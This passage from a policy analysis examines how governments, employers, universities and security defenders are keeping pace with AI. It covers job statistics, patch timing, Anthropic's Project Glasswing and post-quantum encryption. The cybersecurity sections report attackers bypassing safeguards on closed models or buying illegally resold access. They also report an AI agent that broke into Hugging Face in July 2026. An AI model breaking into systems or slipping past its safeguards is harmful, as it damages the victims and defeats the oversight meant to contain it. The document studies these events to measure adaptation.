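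This complaint is reasonable, and history gives the deeper argument some support. General laws against deception or nuisance apply to any new technology without amendment, and the AI Act was better because it took long enough to include general-purpose models. Waiting is a good policy when early harms are small and reversible, since people can learn from each one. Frazier would go further and reserve intervention for proven risks at the frontier. That is harder to defend for an engineered pandemic, because the risk might not be proven until the pandemic happened.

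His proposals about evidence are useful whichever side is right, and Utah has started something similar. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Physicians then review the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

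If the AI makes a bad choice for one patient in 100, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 63% among the first 100 patients and over 99% among the first 500. If it makes a bad choice for one patient in 1,000, doctors have only a 39% chance of seeing a mistake among the first 500. Five hundred patients are enough to detect a 1% error rate but not to rule out rarer errors. That seems acceptable for acne, particularly as the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A pilot for heart drugs would need many more patients at each stage.

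The results will also apply only to the system that the doctors reviewed. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, Utah would have good reason to restart the count. Frequent upgrades could then keep the pilot in its first stages for a long time. That would be inconvenient for Nolla, but the repeated reviews would at least show how much of the earlier evidence carried over.

### How far behind is policy?

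A July 2026 report by the UN's scientific panel on AI found that policymakers were struggling with the pace of development and that AI needs better safeguards, according to *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026). Most of the specialists in European AI policy surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) expected AI to outrun governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade. They were less pessimistic about the AI Act, with 34% saying its risk-based approach was likely or very likely to prove future-proof, 24% saying this was unlikely or very unlikely, and the rest neutral.

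Amodei wrote that early policy actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI. He gave no method for this estimate, and his proposed rules would govern the company he runs. A year may be optimistic, judging by how long earlier AI laws took to take effect. If Congress had taken up his proposal in June 2026 and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the proposal's duties would begin in mid-2027. At the pace of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, they would begin in September 2030.

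The response has also been too uneven for a single figure to describe. Officials now notice incidents within weeks, and legislators can decide on a law within a year if it requires little or addresses a narrow harm. Both are improvements on the AI Act's first years. Carrying out those decisions is further behind. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, and its enforcers are still gathering information. There is hardly any evidence on whether harm per use has fallen.

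The Commission could begin to fill that gap with the questions it has already sent. If it asked the companies every year how many incidents their agents had caused and how many hours the agents had run, it could calculate the number of incidents per hour. The companies would have to define an incident the same way each time, and someone would have to check their answers.

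## Are employers, workers and schools keeping up with AI?

Governments have counted jobs for decades, so the evidence on AI and work is much better than the evidence on AI incidents. But people often merge the questions of whether AI is displacing workers, whether those workers find comparable jobs, and whether the institutions meant to help them are changing. The number of lost jobs measures the size of the problem, not how well a society is adapting to it. A country that loses a million jobs but has nearly everyone back in similar work within months is adapting better than one that loses 50,000 and leaves most of those people permanently poorer.

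### How many businesses use AI?

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then started asking about AI in any business function, instead of only in producing goods and services, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Goldschlag points out that a company that needs AI to make its product and one that has only automated customer service both use AI, but in very different ways. Combining the old and new figures into one trend would make it look as if adoption had nearly doubled in a few weeks.

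Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that it was 40.7% among companies with at least 250 staff.

Other surveys give higher figures because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI last winter employed 32% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, some perhaps without telling their employers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September, but that figure is based on customers of the payments company Ramp, who are probably keener on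 new software than most businesses.

The Census Bureau has also twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer businesses used AI. This is good evidence against mass layoffs up to that point, but weaker evidence about hiring, because a manager who stopped replacing junior staff might still answer "no change".

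### Fewer first jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the best-known evidence on hiring in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study they keep updating. They use records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, then divide them into five groups.

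Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%. In the other three groups, it grew by about 10%. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, every 100 of these jobs would have become 110, but there were only 89, which is 19% fewer. The same calculation for July 2025 gave a gap of 15%.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Employers were hiring fewer beginners, but young people in exposed jobs were not leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, with no similar decline where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

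Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The strongest reason for doubt is that AI-exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to nine. In a larger set of companies with a shorter history, it fell from 19 points to six and was no longer statistically significant. The pandemic may have disrupted students' education and made recent graduates less attractive to employers. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

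Interest rates are another possible explanation. A Brookings review describes research that found job advertisements in exposed occupations declining from 2022, when rates were rising and ChatGPT had not yet come out. But the Stanford gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates barely changed it. AI probably explains some of the gap, though nobody can yet say how much.

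### Why the studies disagree

The Budget Lab at Yale, in an article for Brookings, measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because the mix of occupations stays the same if companies employ the same number of programmers but fewer of them are in their early twenties.

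The missing jobs are also too few to affect national totals much. On the Stanford figures, they equal about 12% of the jobs 22- to 25-year-olds held in 2022, and that age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. The shortfall is therefore little more than 1% of total employment, although it matters a great deal to people looking for their first job.

*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from AI-exposed occupations up to May 2026. Claims did rise among graduates in those occupations and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. In October, exposed workers filed about 49,800 new claims, slightly fewer than in September, according to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026). But someone who has never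 had a job can't claim, so these figures would mostly miss a fall in hiring.

The studies also cover different employers. ADP's records over-represent large companies, so a young person who joins a start-up outside the sample can be mistaken for someone without a job. Over a comparable period up to 2024, the payroll data showed a gap of 13 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups, while a large government survey showed a gap of only two points. The two sources showed similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference came from education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau had changed how it estimates immigration.

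Some of the largest figures depend on an assumption about what would have happened without AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. The actual fall since April 2023 is about 700,000, and the researchers who made the estimate say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the 1.5 million gap.

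Employers' announcements of job cuts are also hard to interpret. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026) found that employers blamed AI for 116,175 planned cuts between January and August 2026, about 22% of the total. But a chief executive may blame AI rather than admit that sales are weak. And announcements cover only a small part of all job losses. Employers announced about 530,000 cuts in those eight months, while official figures show that about 2.5 million people a year lost jobs between 2023 and 2025.

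### What happened to people who lost their jobs

Those official figures come from a government survey that asks every two years whether people lost a job in the previous three calendar years because their employer closed or moved, abolished their position or had too little work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the previous survey.

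In January 2026, 66.1% of these displaced workers had work, almost the same share as two years before. But among those who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49% earned at least as much as they had in the old one, down from about 62%.

This result is weak evidence that the country is getting worse at dealing with job losses from AI, because the survey covers losses from every cause and people in the previous round were looking for work in an unusually strong labour market. The survey also mixes people who had been looking for three years with people who had been looking for a month, so it can't show how many found work within a year.

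Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimates that worldwide employment in call centres, whose work is exposed to AI, is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show lower headcount than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general slump would have affected both, so AI is a plausible cause.

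Half of the call-centre workers who changed jobs in those middle-income countries went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, software or data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. These percentages exclude workers who didn't find another job.

The Philippines appears to be an exception. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes overseas call-centre employment as growing rapidly. The Philippine figure includes other outsourced work, such as information technology, and one country can gain jobs from richer countries while the world total falls. Revelio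 also relies heavily on online professional profiles, which call-centre staff may not keep up to date. Even so, these accounts don't fully agree about middle-income countries, and resolving the disagreement would require a count from employers' payrolls.

Some researchers try to predict which workers would cope with losing their jobs to AI. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores 356 occupations on characteristics that help people change jobs, which include age and local population density, according to a Brookings article. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, while 6.1 million workers are in occupations with both high exposure and low capacity to adapt.

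This score measures preparedness, so it needs testing against outcomes. A rough test using the official survey gives it little support. Displaced managers and professionals, who should mostly score well, had a re-employment rate of 65.3%, almost the same as the 65.2% for service workers. The professionals may still have found better jobs, or had savings that let them search for longer.

### Are employers and benefit systems changing?

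Unemployment insurance is the main American programme for people who lose their jobs. California pays up to half of a worker's previous earnings for up to 26 weeks, capped at $450 a week. A call-centre worker who earned $800 a week would receive $400, but a programmer who earned $2,500 would receive $450, or 18% of previous earnings. The cap means the programme replaces the smallest share of earnings for higher-paid workers, including some of the workers most exposed to AI.

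Many people also don't claim unemployment benefits. The California researchers studied six large employers that had announced layoffs and attributed them to AI. According to TechInformed, about 58% of the affected staff claimed within ten weeks. Some of the rest may have found work quickly. Some people don't qualify, including the self-employed and young people who haven't earned enough, so the programme does little for graduates who haven't yet been hired.

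Retraining can help workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. The Harvard Gazette (2025) describes a study of such workers, many of them former customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks. After job training, they earned about $1,470 more a quarter than similar workers who had received only help with job searching. Those who trained for AI-intensive work gained 29% less than those who trained more generally. But the training took place between 2012 and 2023, almost entirely before ChatGPT, and some of the jobs the trainees moved into may now be exposed too.

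Employers could reduce the harm by redesigning junior jobs instead of abolishing them. Ford seems to have learned part of this by accident. A commentary in Lichtenberg (2026), *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, describes how Ford tried to replace veteran engineers with 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and other automated systems. The company adapted to the technology only after quality disappointed, by rehiring experienced engineers, who trained the systems and mentored younger staff.

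Other companies have less reason to train beginners, because they can save money by using AI for junior work and hiring experienced people trained elsewhere. If most companies do this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI heavily, but almost unchanged across the wider economy.

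### The statistics that would show adaptation

Some useful data now arrive quickly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates its figures on young workers every month, and California published its October claims data on 12 November. Data on what happens to people after they lose their jobs take much longer to arrive.

| Indicator | Best regular US source | Delay | What is missing |
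|---|---|---|---|
| Re-employment within a year | Official survey every two years | About seven months after each survey | A follow-up at a fixed interval; whether AI was the cause |
| Earnings after displacement | The same survey | About seven months after each survey | Repeated measurements of the same people |
| Entry-level hiring | Payroll data from one company | One or two months | Many small and new businesses |
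| Retraining that leads to jobs | Occasional research studies | Often years | A regular series by previous occupation and type of course |
| Reach of unemployment insurance | State claims, including California's AI tracker | About two weeks in California | The share of all job losers who receive help |
| Reach of wage insurance | None | Not applicable | A general national programme to measure |

Someone who lost a job in January 2026 will first appear in the displacement survey of January 2028. If the government keeps to its usual timetable, the results will come out that August. By then, at the recent pace, AI time horizons would have grown about 200-fold.

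Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal dataset would record every worker's age and occupation and be updated frequently. It would show whether young people missing from ADP's records had found work at smaller companies. To measure adaptation, it would also have to follow people after they stopped working, which a statistics office could do by linking job records to benefit claims and training courses. Linking these records would raise serious privacy questions, but it could replace many of the guesses in the current debate.

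### Anthropic's plan for job displacement

Anthropic published an economic framework alongside Amodei's June essay on AI policy. Whatever happens to employment, it recommends more money for statistical agencies, staff who can interpret the data, and benefit systems that can expand quickly. Its other proposals depend on how many people are out of work.

At about 5% unemployment, the government would fund training, make it easier to enter licensed occupations, and reward companies that retrain staff instead of dismissing them. It would also introduce wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If a worker's pay fell from $1,000 a week to $800, a scheme that covered half the loss would pay $100 a week. At 10% unemployment, the government would prioritize larger unemployment benefits, help for particular industries, and support with basic needs.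 If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, it would need new taxes and a lasting way to replace people's incomes, perhaps through a basic income or a publicly owned investment fund.

Many people in the latest displacement survey had found jobs that paid less, a problem wage insurance would address. But unemployment could be a poor signal of when to act, because a graduate who can't find office work may take a job in a café or return to university, and neither raises the unemployment rate. Anthropic accepts that governments should also watch wages, underemployment and how many people have left the workforce, but it defines its three scenarios by unemployment.

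The company has committed $200 million to research on such policies and $150 million to a fellowship for people early in their careers. It has an interest in how governments respond, because it sells the technology and because some of its proposals would make rapid adoption easier to tolerate. It concedes that AI may advance so fast that some of its proposals become inadequate before anyone can carry them out.

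Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would put more weight on keeping people in work. According to Irwin and Brown, he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. More jobs would also help people who already have jobs, because employers would have to compete for them. His approach would suit a period when AI replaces some kinds of work but leaves plenty of others. It would be harder to sustain if AI could also do most of the new jobs.

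### Universities after ChatGPT

Universities are a convenient case for measuring how long institutions take to respond to AI, because the starting date is clear. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and students could soon use it to write essays and solve problem sets at home. In January 2026, senior leaders at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked a committee to study AI in teaching and research training. They released its report on 25 August, as MIT's president announced in *AI and education* (Kornbluth, 2026). That was almost 45 months after ChatGPT's release. A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2022 would normally have graduated before the report came out.

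According to Blekhman's *Universities are failing this AI moment* (2026), the committee found that take-home essays and problem sets no longer measure what they used to, and that students and instructors increasingly suspect each other of misusing AI. Higher Ed Dive reports that the committee recommends having students write by hand in class early in a project, then meet regular deadlines and get feedback at each stage. It opposes limiting the number of top grades because more competition would tempt students to rely on AI.

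MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) recommends that every class have a clear AI policy and explain the reasons for it, but MIT still had no institution-wide rules that autumn. Brown University started earlier and took longer. Its committee began work in March 2025 and delivered a draft in February 2026, according to the *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations*.

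Blekhman, a scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that universities normally respond to anything new by forming a committee, commissioning a report, forming another committee to carry it out and trying the results in one department. At their recent pace, AI time horizons would have grown about fourfold in the eight months that MIT's committee worked. The committee's advice may stay useful for longer than that growth suggests, since a student writing by hand in a supervised room can't easily use any model, however capable.

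Measuring the lag by the date of a report also exaggerates it, because many instructors changed their own courses without waiting for one. The resulting policies are inconsistent. California State University is paying OpenAI $39 million to give staff and almost half a million students access to ChatGPT, yet 40% of its faculty forbid or discourage AI in class. In a 2026 survey of British undergraduates that Blekhman cites, 95% used AI in some form, while 37% agreed that their institution encouraged them to use generative AI and 36% disagreed. Chicago offers all its students an AI model, but has banned AI, laptops and phones from its core social science courses.

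Banning AI can protect an exam from cheating, but it also takes away some chances to learn to use AI well. To find out whether students are learning more or less, a university could give each year's students a comparable supervised test without AI. If coursework marks rose while test results fell, the coursework would no longer be a good measure of learning. A separate test could measure how well students work with AI, including whether they catch its mistakes.

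Better exams won't solve the problem graduates face in finding work. The Stanford researchers found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on knowledge from courses and textbooks, and that experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Students therefore have more reason to seek practical experience, but MIT's committee warns that faculty there may start using AI agents instead of undergraduate research assistants. If MIT counted the research places it offers undergraduates each year, it would know within a term or two whether this was happening.

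## Are defenders keeping up with AI-assisted attacks?

Computer security provides faster data and a more direct measure of adaptation than job statistics, which can take years to arrive and seldom show whether AI was the cause. When someone publishes a flaw in a program, attackers can start working out how to exploit it, and everyone who runs the program needs to install a fix, called a patch. For that flaw, defenders have kept up if most systems have the patch before the first attack. Comparing the timing of patches and attacks shows whether the defence arrived soon enough, while national assessments count things that should help, such as security staff.

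### How fast attackers and defenders move

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws for which it has evidence of real attacks. For each one, it measures the time from entry in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list, to the earliest evidence of exploitation. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

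Other figures in the same report complicate the evidence that attackers are speeding up. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. A newly published flaw also became less likely to come under attack in its first month. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, in line with the previous two years, even though the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months.

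The median can also fall without anyone attacking faster. About 30% of the flaws VulnCheck added to its list in early 2026 were more than a year old. If companies suddenly publish far more new flaws, and attackers keep choosing among old and new ones much as before, the typical exploited flaw will be younger.

Other security companies report very different times to exploitation. SecurityBrief US's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026) gives an average of minus one day, based on records from more than 10,000 organisations. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull an average below zero. For example, if three flaws are attacked 113 days before publication, 30 days after and 80 days after, the average is minus one day but the median is 30 days. Anyone comparing two years should therefore use one company's method for both.

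The best-known figures on patching come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. They are for flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as exploited. According to CyberScoop, organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43.

Defenders may have slowed down because they had more to do. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organisation had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11. The share fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%, which works out to about four flaws per organisation in each year. This estimate is rough because it applies an overall share to a median, but it suggests that organisations patched about as many flaws as before while the number they had to patch grew by almost half.

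CPO Magazine (2026) points out that Verizon's data stop at the end of October 2025. AI models released in 2026 therefore can't explain the slowdown, and Verizon's figures can't yet show how defenders coped with those models.

### A window of exposure

Suppose 1,000 organisations run the same program and the median time to patch it is 43 days. If the same share of the unpatched organisations patches each day, 500 will still be vulnerable after 43 days and 250 after 86. The table shows how many are still vulnerable when the first attack comes.

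| Median days to patch | First attack (days after publication) | Organisations still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 120 | 74 |
| 43 | 80 | 275 |
| 43 | 10 | 851 |
| 3 | 10 | 99 |
| Any | 0 | 1,000 |

The first two rows use the older and newer medians from Verizon and VulnCheck. Patching took about a third longer and attacks came a third sooner, but the number of organisations exposed almost quadrupled. Someone who compared only the latest medians, 43 days for patching and 80 for attacks, might have concluded that defenders were comfortably ahead.

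The real figures could be considerably worse, because Verizon counts from when an organisation detects the flaw on its own systems, which may be well after publication, and because some systems never get the patch. The two companies' data also cover different periods and different lists of flaws, so the table illustrates how the two delays interact but isn't an estimate of how many organisations were exposed in any year.

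CISA's latest directive recommends patching within as little as three days when a flaw is especially dangerous, for instance because attackers are already using it. The fourth row shows how much that would help if organisations patched that quickly. Fast patching can't prevent the first attack in the last row, because it comes by the day the flaw is published. Organisations therefore also need protections that don't depend on a patch, such as a second login step and careful monitoring.

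### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better than its predecessors at exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from the public. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the programme began with twelve major technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the purpose as giving defenders "a window of time" before similar models reached malicious actors. Glasswing was an attempt to use what Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

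Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That total comes from a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders can't check it. The public record also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products, as Cornelißen notes in *Glasswing* (2026).

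Outsiders can follow what happened to open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned this software and published a running count of vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
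| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over that period, and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived, although some reports will turn out to be mistaken or unimportant. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to slow down.

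Companies fixing their own code were much faster. Business customers used Anthropic's scanning tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release, or about 100 a day. The comparison is loose, but Anthropic plausibly attributes the difference to companies being able to change their own code without finding a volunteer and agreeing on a disclosure date. AI had made flaws easy to find, and the delay was now in having people check and fix them.

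Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release a fix, not when users install it, so the installation delay in Verizon's figures adds to the time it takes to fix a flaw.

### How critics counted the fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and calls this "a staggering failure". According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the larger number includes every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone had checked it. It is therefore a poor denominator, since maintainers could hardly have fixed flaws that nobody had reported to them.

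The number of fixes is also in dispute. VulnCheck's figure of 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, while Anthropic's summary gives 629. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the summary showed 421. On either count, maintainers had fixed a small minority of the reported flaws.

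VulnCheck's criticisms of quality are stronger. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. Mistaken reports still take up volunteers' time, so sending more reports could delay the most important fixes.

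Between September and November, the number of findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from two to well over 1,600. Part of the increase may come from Anthropic updating its records in large batches. But if other people were independently finding the same flaws, attackers could find them too, and a flaw that waits months for a human reviewer may not stay secret.

Attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck sees this as a reason to doubt the danger, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of Glasswing. Attackers had exploited 1.3% of all flaws known to have been found with AI's help, compared with about 1.4% of flaws overall, so AI-found flaws don't seem unusually likely or unlikely to be exploited. A better test would compare attacks on projects that Anthropic scanned early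 with attacks on similar projects that it scanned later.

### When the window closed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public in June 2026, but with safeguards that blocked most hacking work. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, attackers would have gained similar ability without such safeguards between August and November 2026, ending defenders' head start. Some attackers could have gained it earlier by bypassing the safeguards on a closed model or stealing access to one.

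Software companies among the original partners had four to seven months to prepare, but most defenders had less. Anthropic let business customers scan their code with a Mythos model from 21 August, and opened a broader programme for vetted security teams on 6 October. Security teams admitted in October had a few weeks at best.

Wider access lets honest defenders do more, but it also makes it more damaging for Anthropic to approve the wrong team. The Hacker News describes a test in which Anthropic's safeguards blocked 46 of 50 hacking tasks for teams with the most restricted kind of approved access to Claude Opus 5.5. Teams approved to simulate attacks had no tasks blocked, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

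### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, but AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

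Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches involving unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 reports a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, Newsweek, 2026).

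The number of reported breaches depends on three things:

reported breaches = attempted attacks × share that succeed × share that victims report

An eightfold rise in Japan's reported breaches could mean that attackers made eight times as many attempts and nothing else changed. It could also mean that they made four times as many attempts and the share of breaches reported doubled. Or attempts might have risen 16-fold while better defences halved the share that succeeded, in which case Japan would have adapted despite the rise.

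The British evidence points mainly to more attempts. Attackers were using tools that cost little to run at scale, against weaknesses that had existed for years. The NCSC says these tools are easy to detect, so victims may also have noticed a larger share of the attacks. The agency warned that future tools might be harder to detect. If so, the number of reported breaches could fall while the real number kept rising.

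Many organisations had not taken available precautions that they, or at least their advisers, knew about, though none of this evidence suggests that defences got worse. The Record reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer had urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovered old flaws.

Decoys could help separate these explanations. VulnCheck already runs real, deliberately vulnerable computers on the internet and records attacks on them. If a government ran the same set of decoys every month, it could count attempted attacks without relying on victims' reports. It could then compare the trend with confirmed breaches in a fixed group of organisations that had agreed to regular outside checks. If attempts rose tenfold and breaches only doubled, the group's defences would have improved.

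Specialists disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. VulnCheck expects early access to the best models to favour defenders, who can fix flaws before attackers find them. David Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable. Both could be right, since a company checking a new product before its release has an advantage over attackers that a hospital running ten-year-old, unmaintained software lacks.

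Defenders also have less and less time to respond. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks from start to finish. By 1 December two models had solved the hardest simulation the institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and the NCSC was advising organisations to patch within hours. The median time to patch in Verizon's latest data was 43 days.

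### After the Hugging Face incident

Investigators can time the response to a single incident in the same way. After an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the institutions involved had to detect the intrusion, disclose it, work out what had happened and change their practices. METR investigated independently, alongside the inquiries by California and the European Commission.

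An outside investigation is better than letting a company assess itself. But METR has no legal power to demand documents or make a company follow its advice, so an investigation like this depends largely on cooperation. An official accident investigator could require both companies to provide evidence and would still be available to investigate the next incident.

The final step, changing practices, is the hardest to time, and the Commission was still asking about it in late November. A useful public record would include the hours from intrusion to detection and from detection to containment, the days until disclosure, and the date of each change in practice. Someone would then have to repeat the test that the original safeguards failed. If a later incident took half as long to detect and contain, that would be some evidence that the companies had learned from what happened in July.

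### Replacing the world's encryption

Some defences take much longer to replace than a flawed program. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that now protects most internet traffic. Nobody has built such a computer, but an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them when one exists. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in 2024. Britain has asked organisations to finish the most urgent replacements by 2031 and the rest by 2035, about four decades after Shor's result.

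The delay matters most for information that has to stay secret for a long time. Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for 20 years, meets its deadline by changing its encryption in 2031, and a suitable quantum computer arrives in 2040. An attacker who had copied the hospital's records from 2020 to 2031 could then read those 11 years of records while they were still sensitive.

Web traffic has moved quickly to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, used it. A few companies make most browsers and run much of the web's infrastructure, and they could switch it on without asking users to do anything. Factory equipment, payment terminals and digital signatures will take longer, because many separate owners have to find and replace the old methods.

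Most of the new standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking the encryption means solving a problem such as finding a very short path between points, which cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results from an internal Claude model, including a much faster quantum method for certain lattice problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, found that the method does not break the main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new encryption.

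The experts responded to the lattice results within days. NIST announced on 3 December that it had assessed them and remained confident in its standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that US officials urged a faster switch to those standards in the same week, because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

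An organisation that replaces one cryptographic method with another may have to do so again if AI finds a better attack. NIST has prepared for this by standardising a signature method that does not use lattices, and in 2025 it chose a backup encryption method based on different mathematics. These alternatives help only if organisations can switch to them quickly. A bank could test this by changing the method on a copy of its systems every year and timing the switch. That time would be more informative than the percentage of its systems that currently use ML-KEM.

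### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA by sending its sequence to a manufacturer. Screening means checking the sequence and the customer before filling the order, so that someone can't simply buy the genes of a dangerous virus. This check becomes more important as AI gets better at helping novices with biology, because it applies when a plan on a computer turns into physical material.

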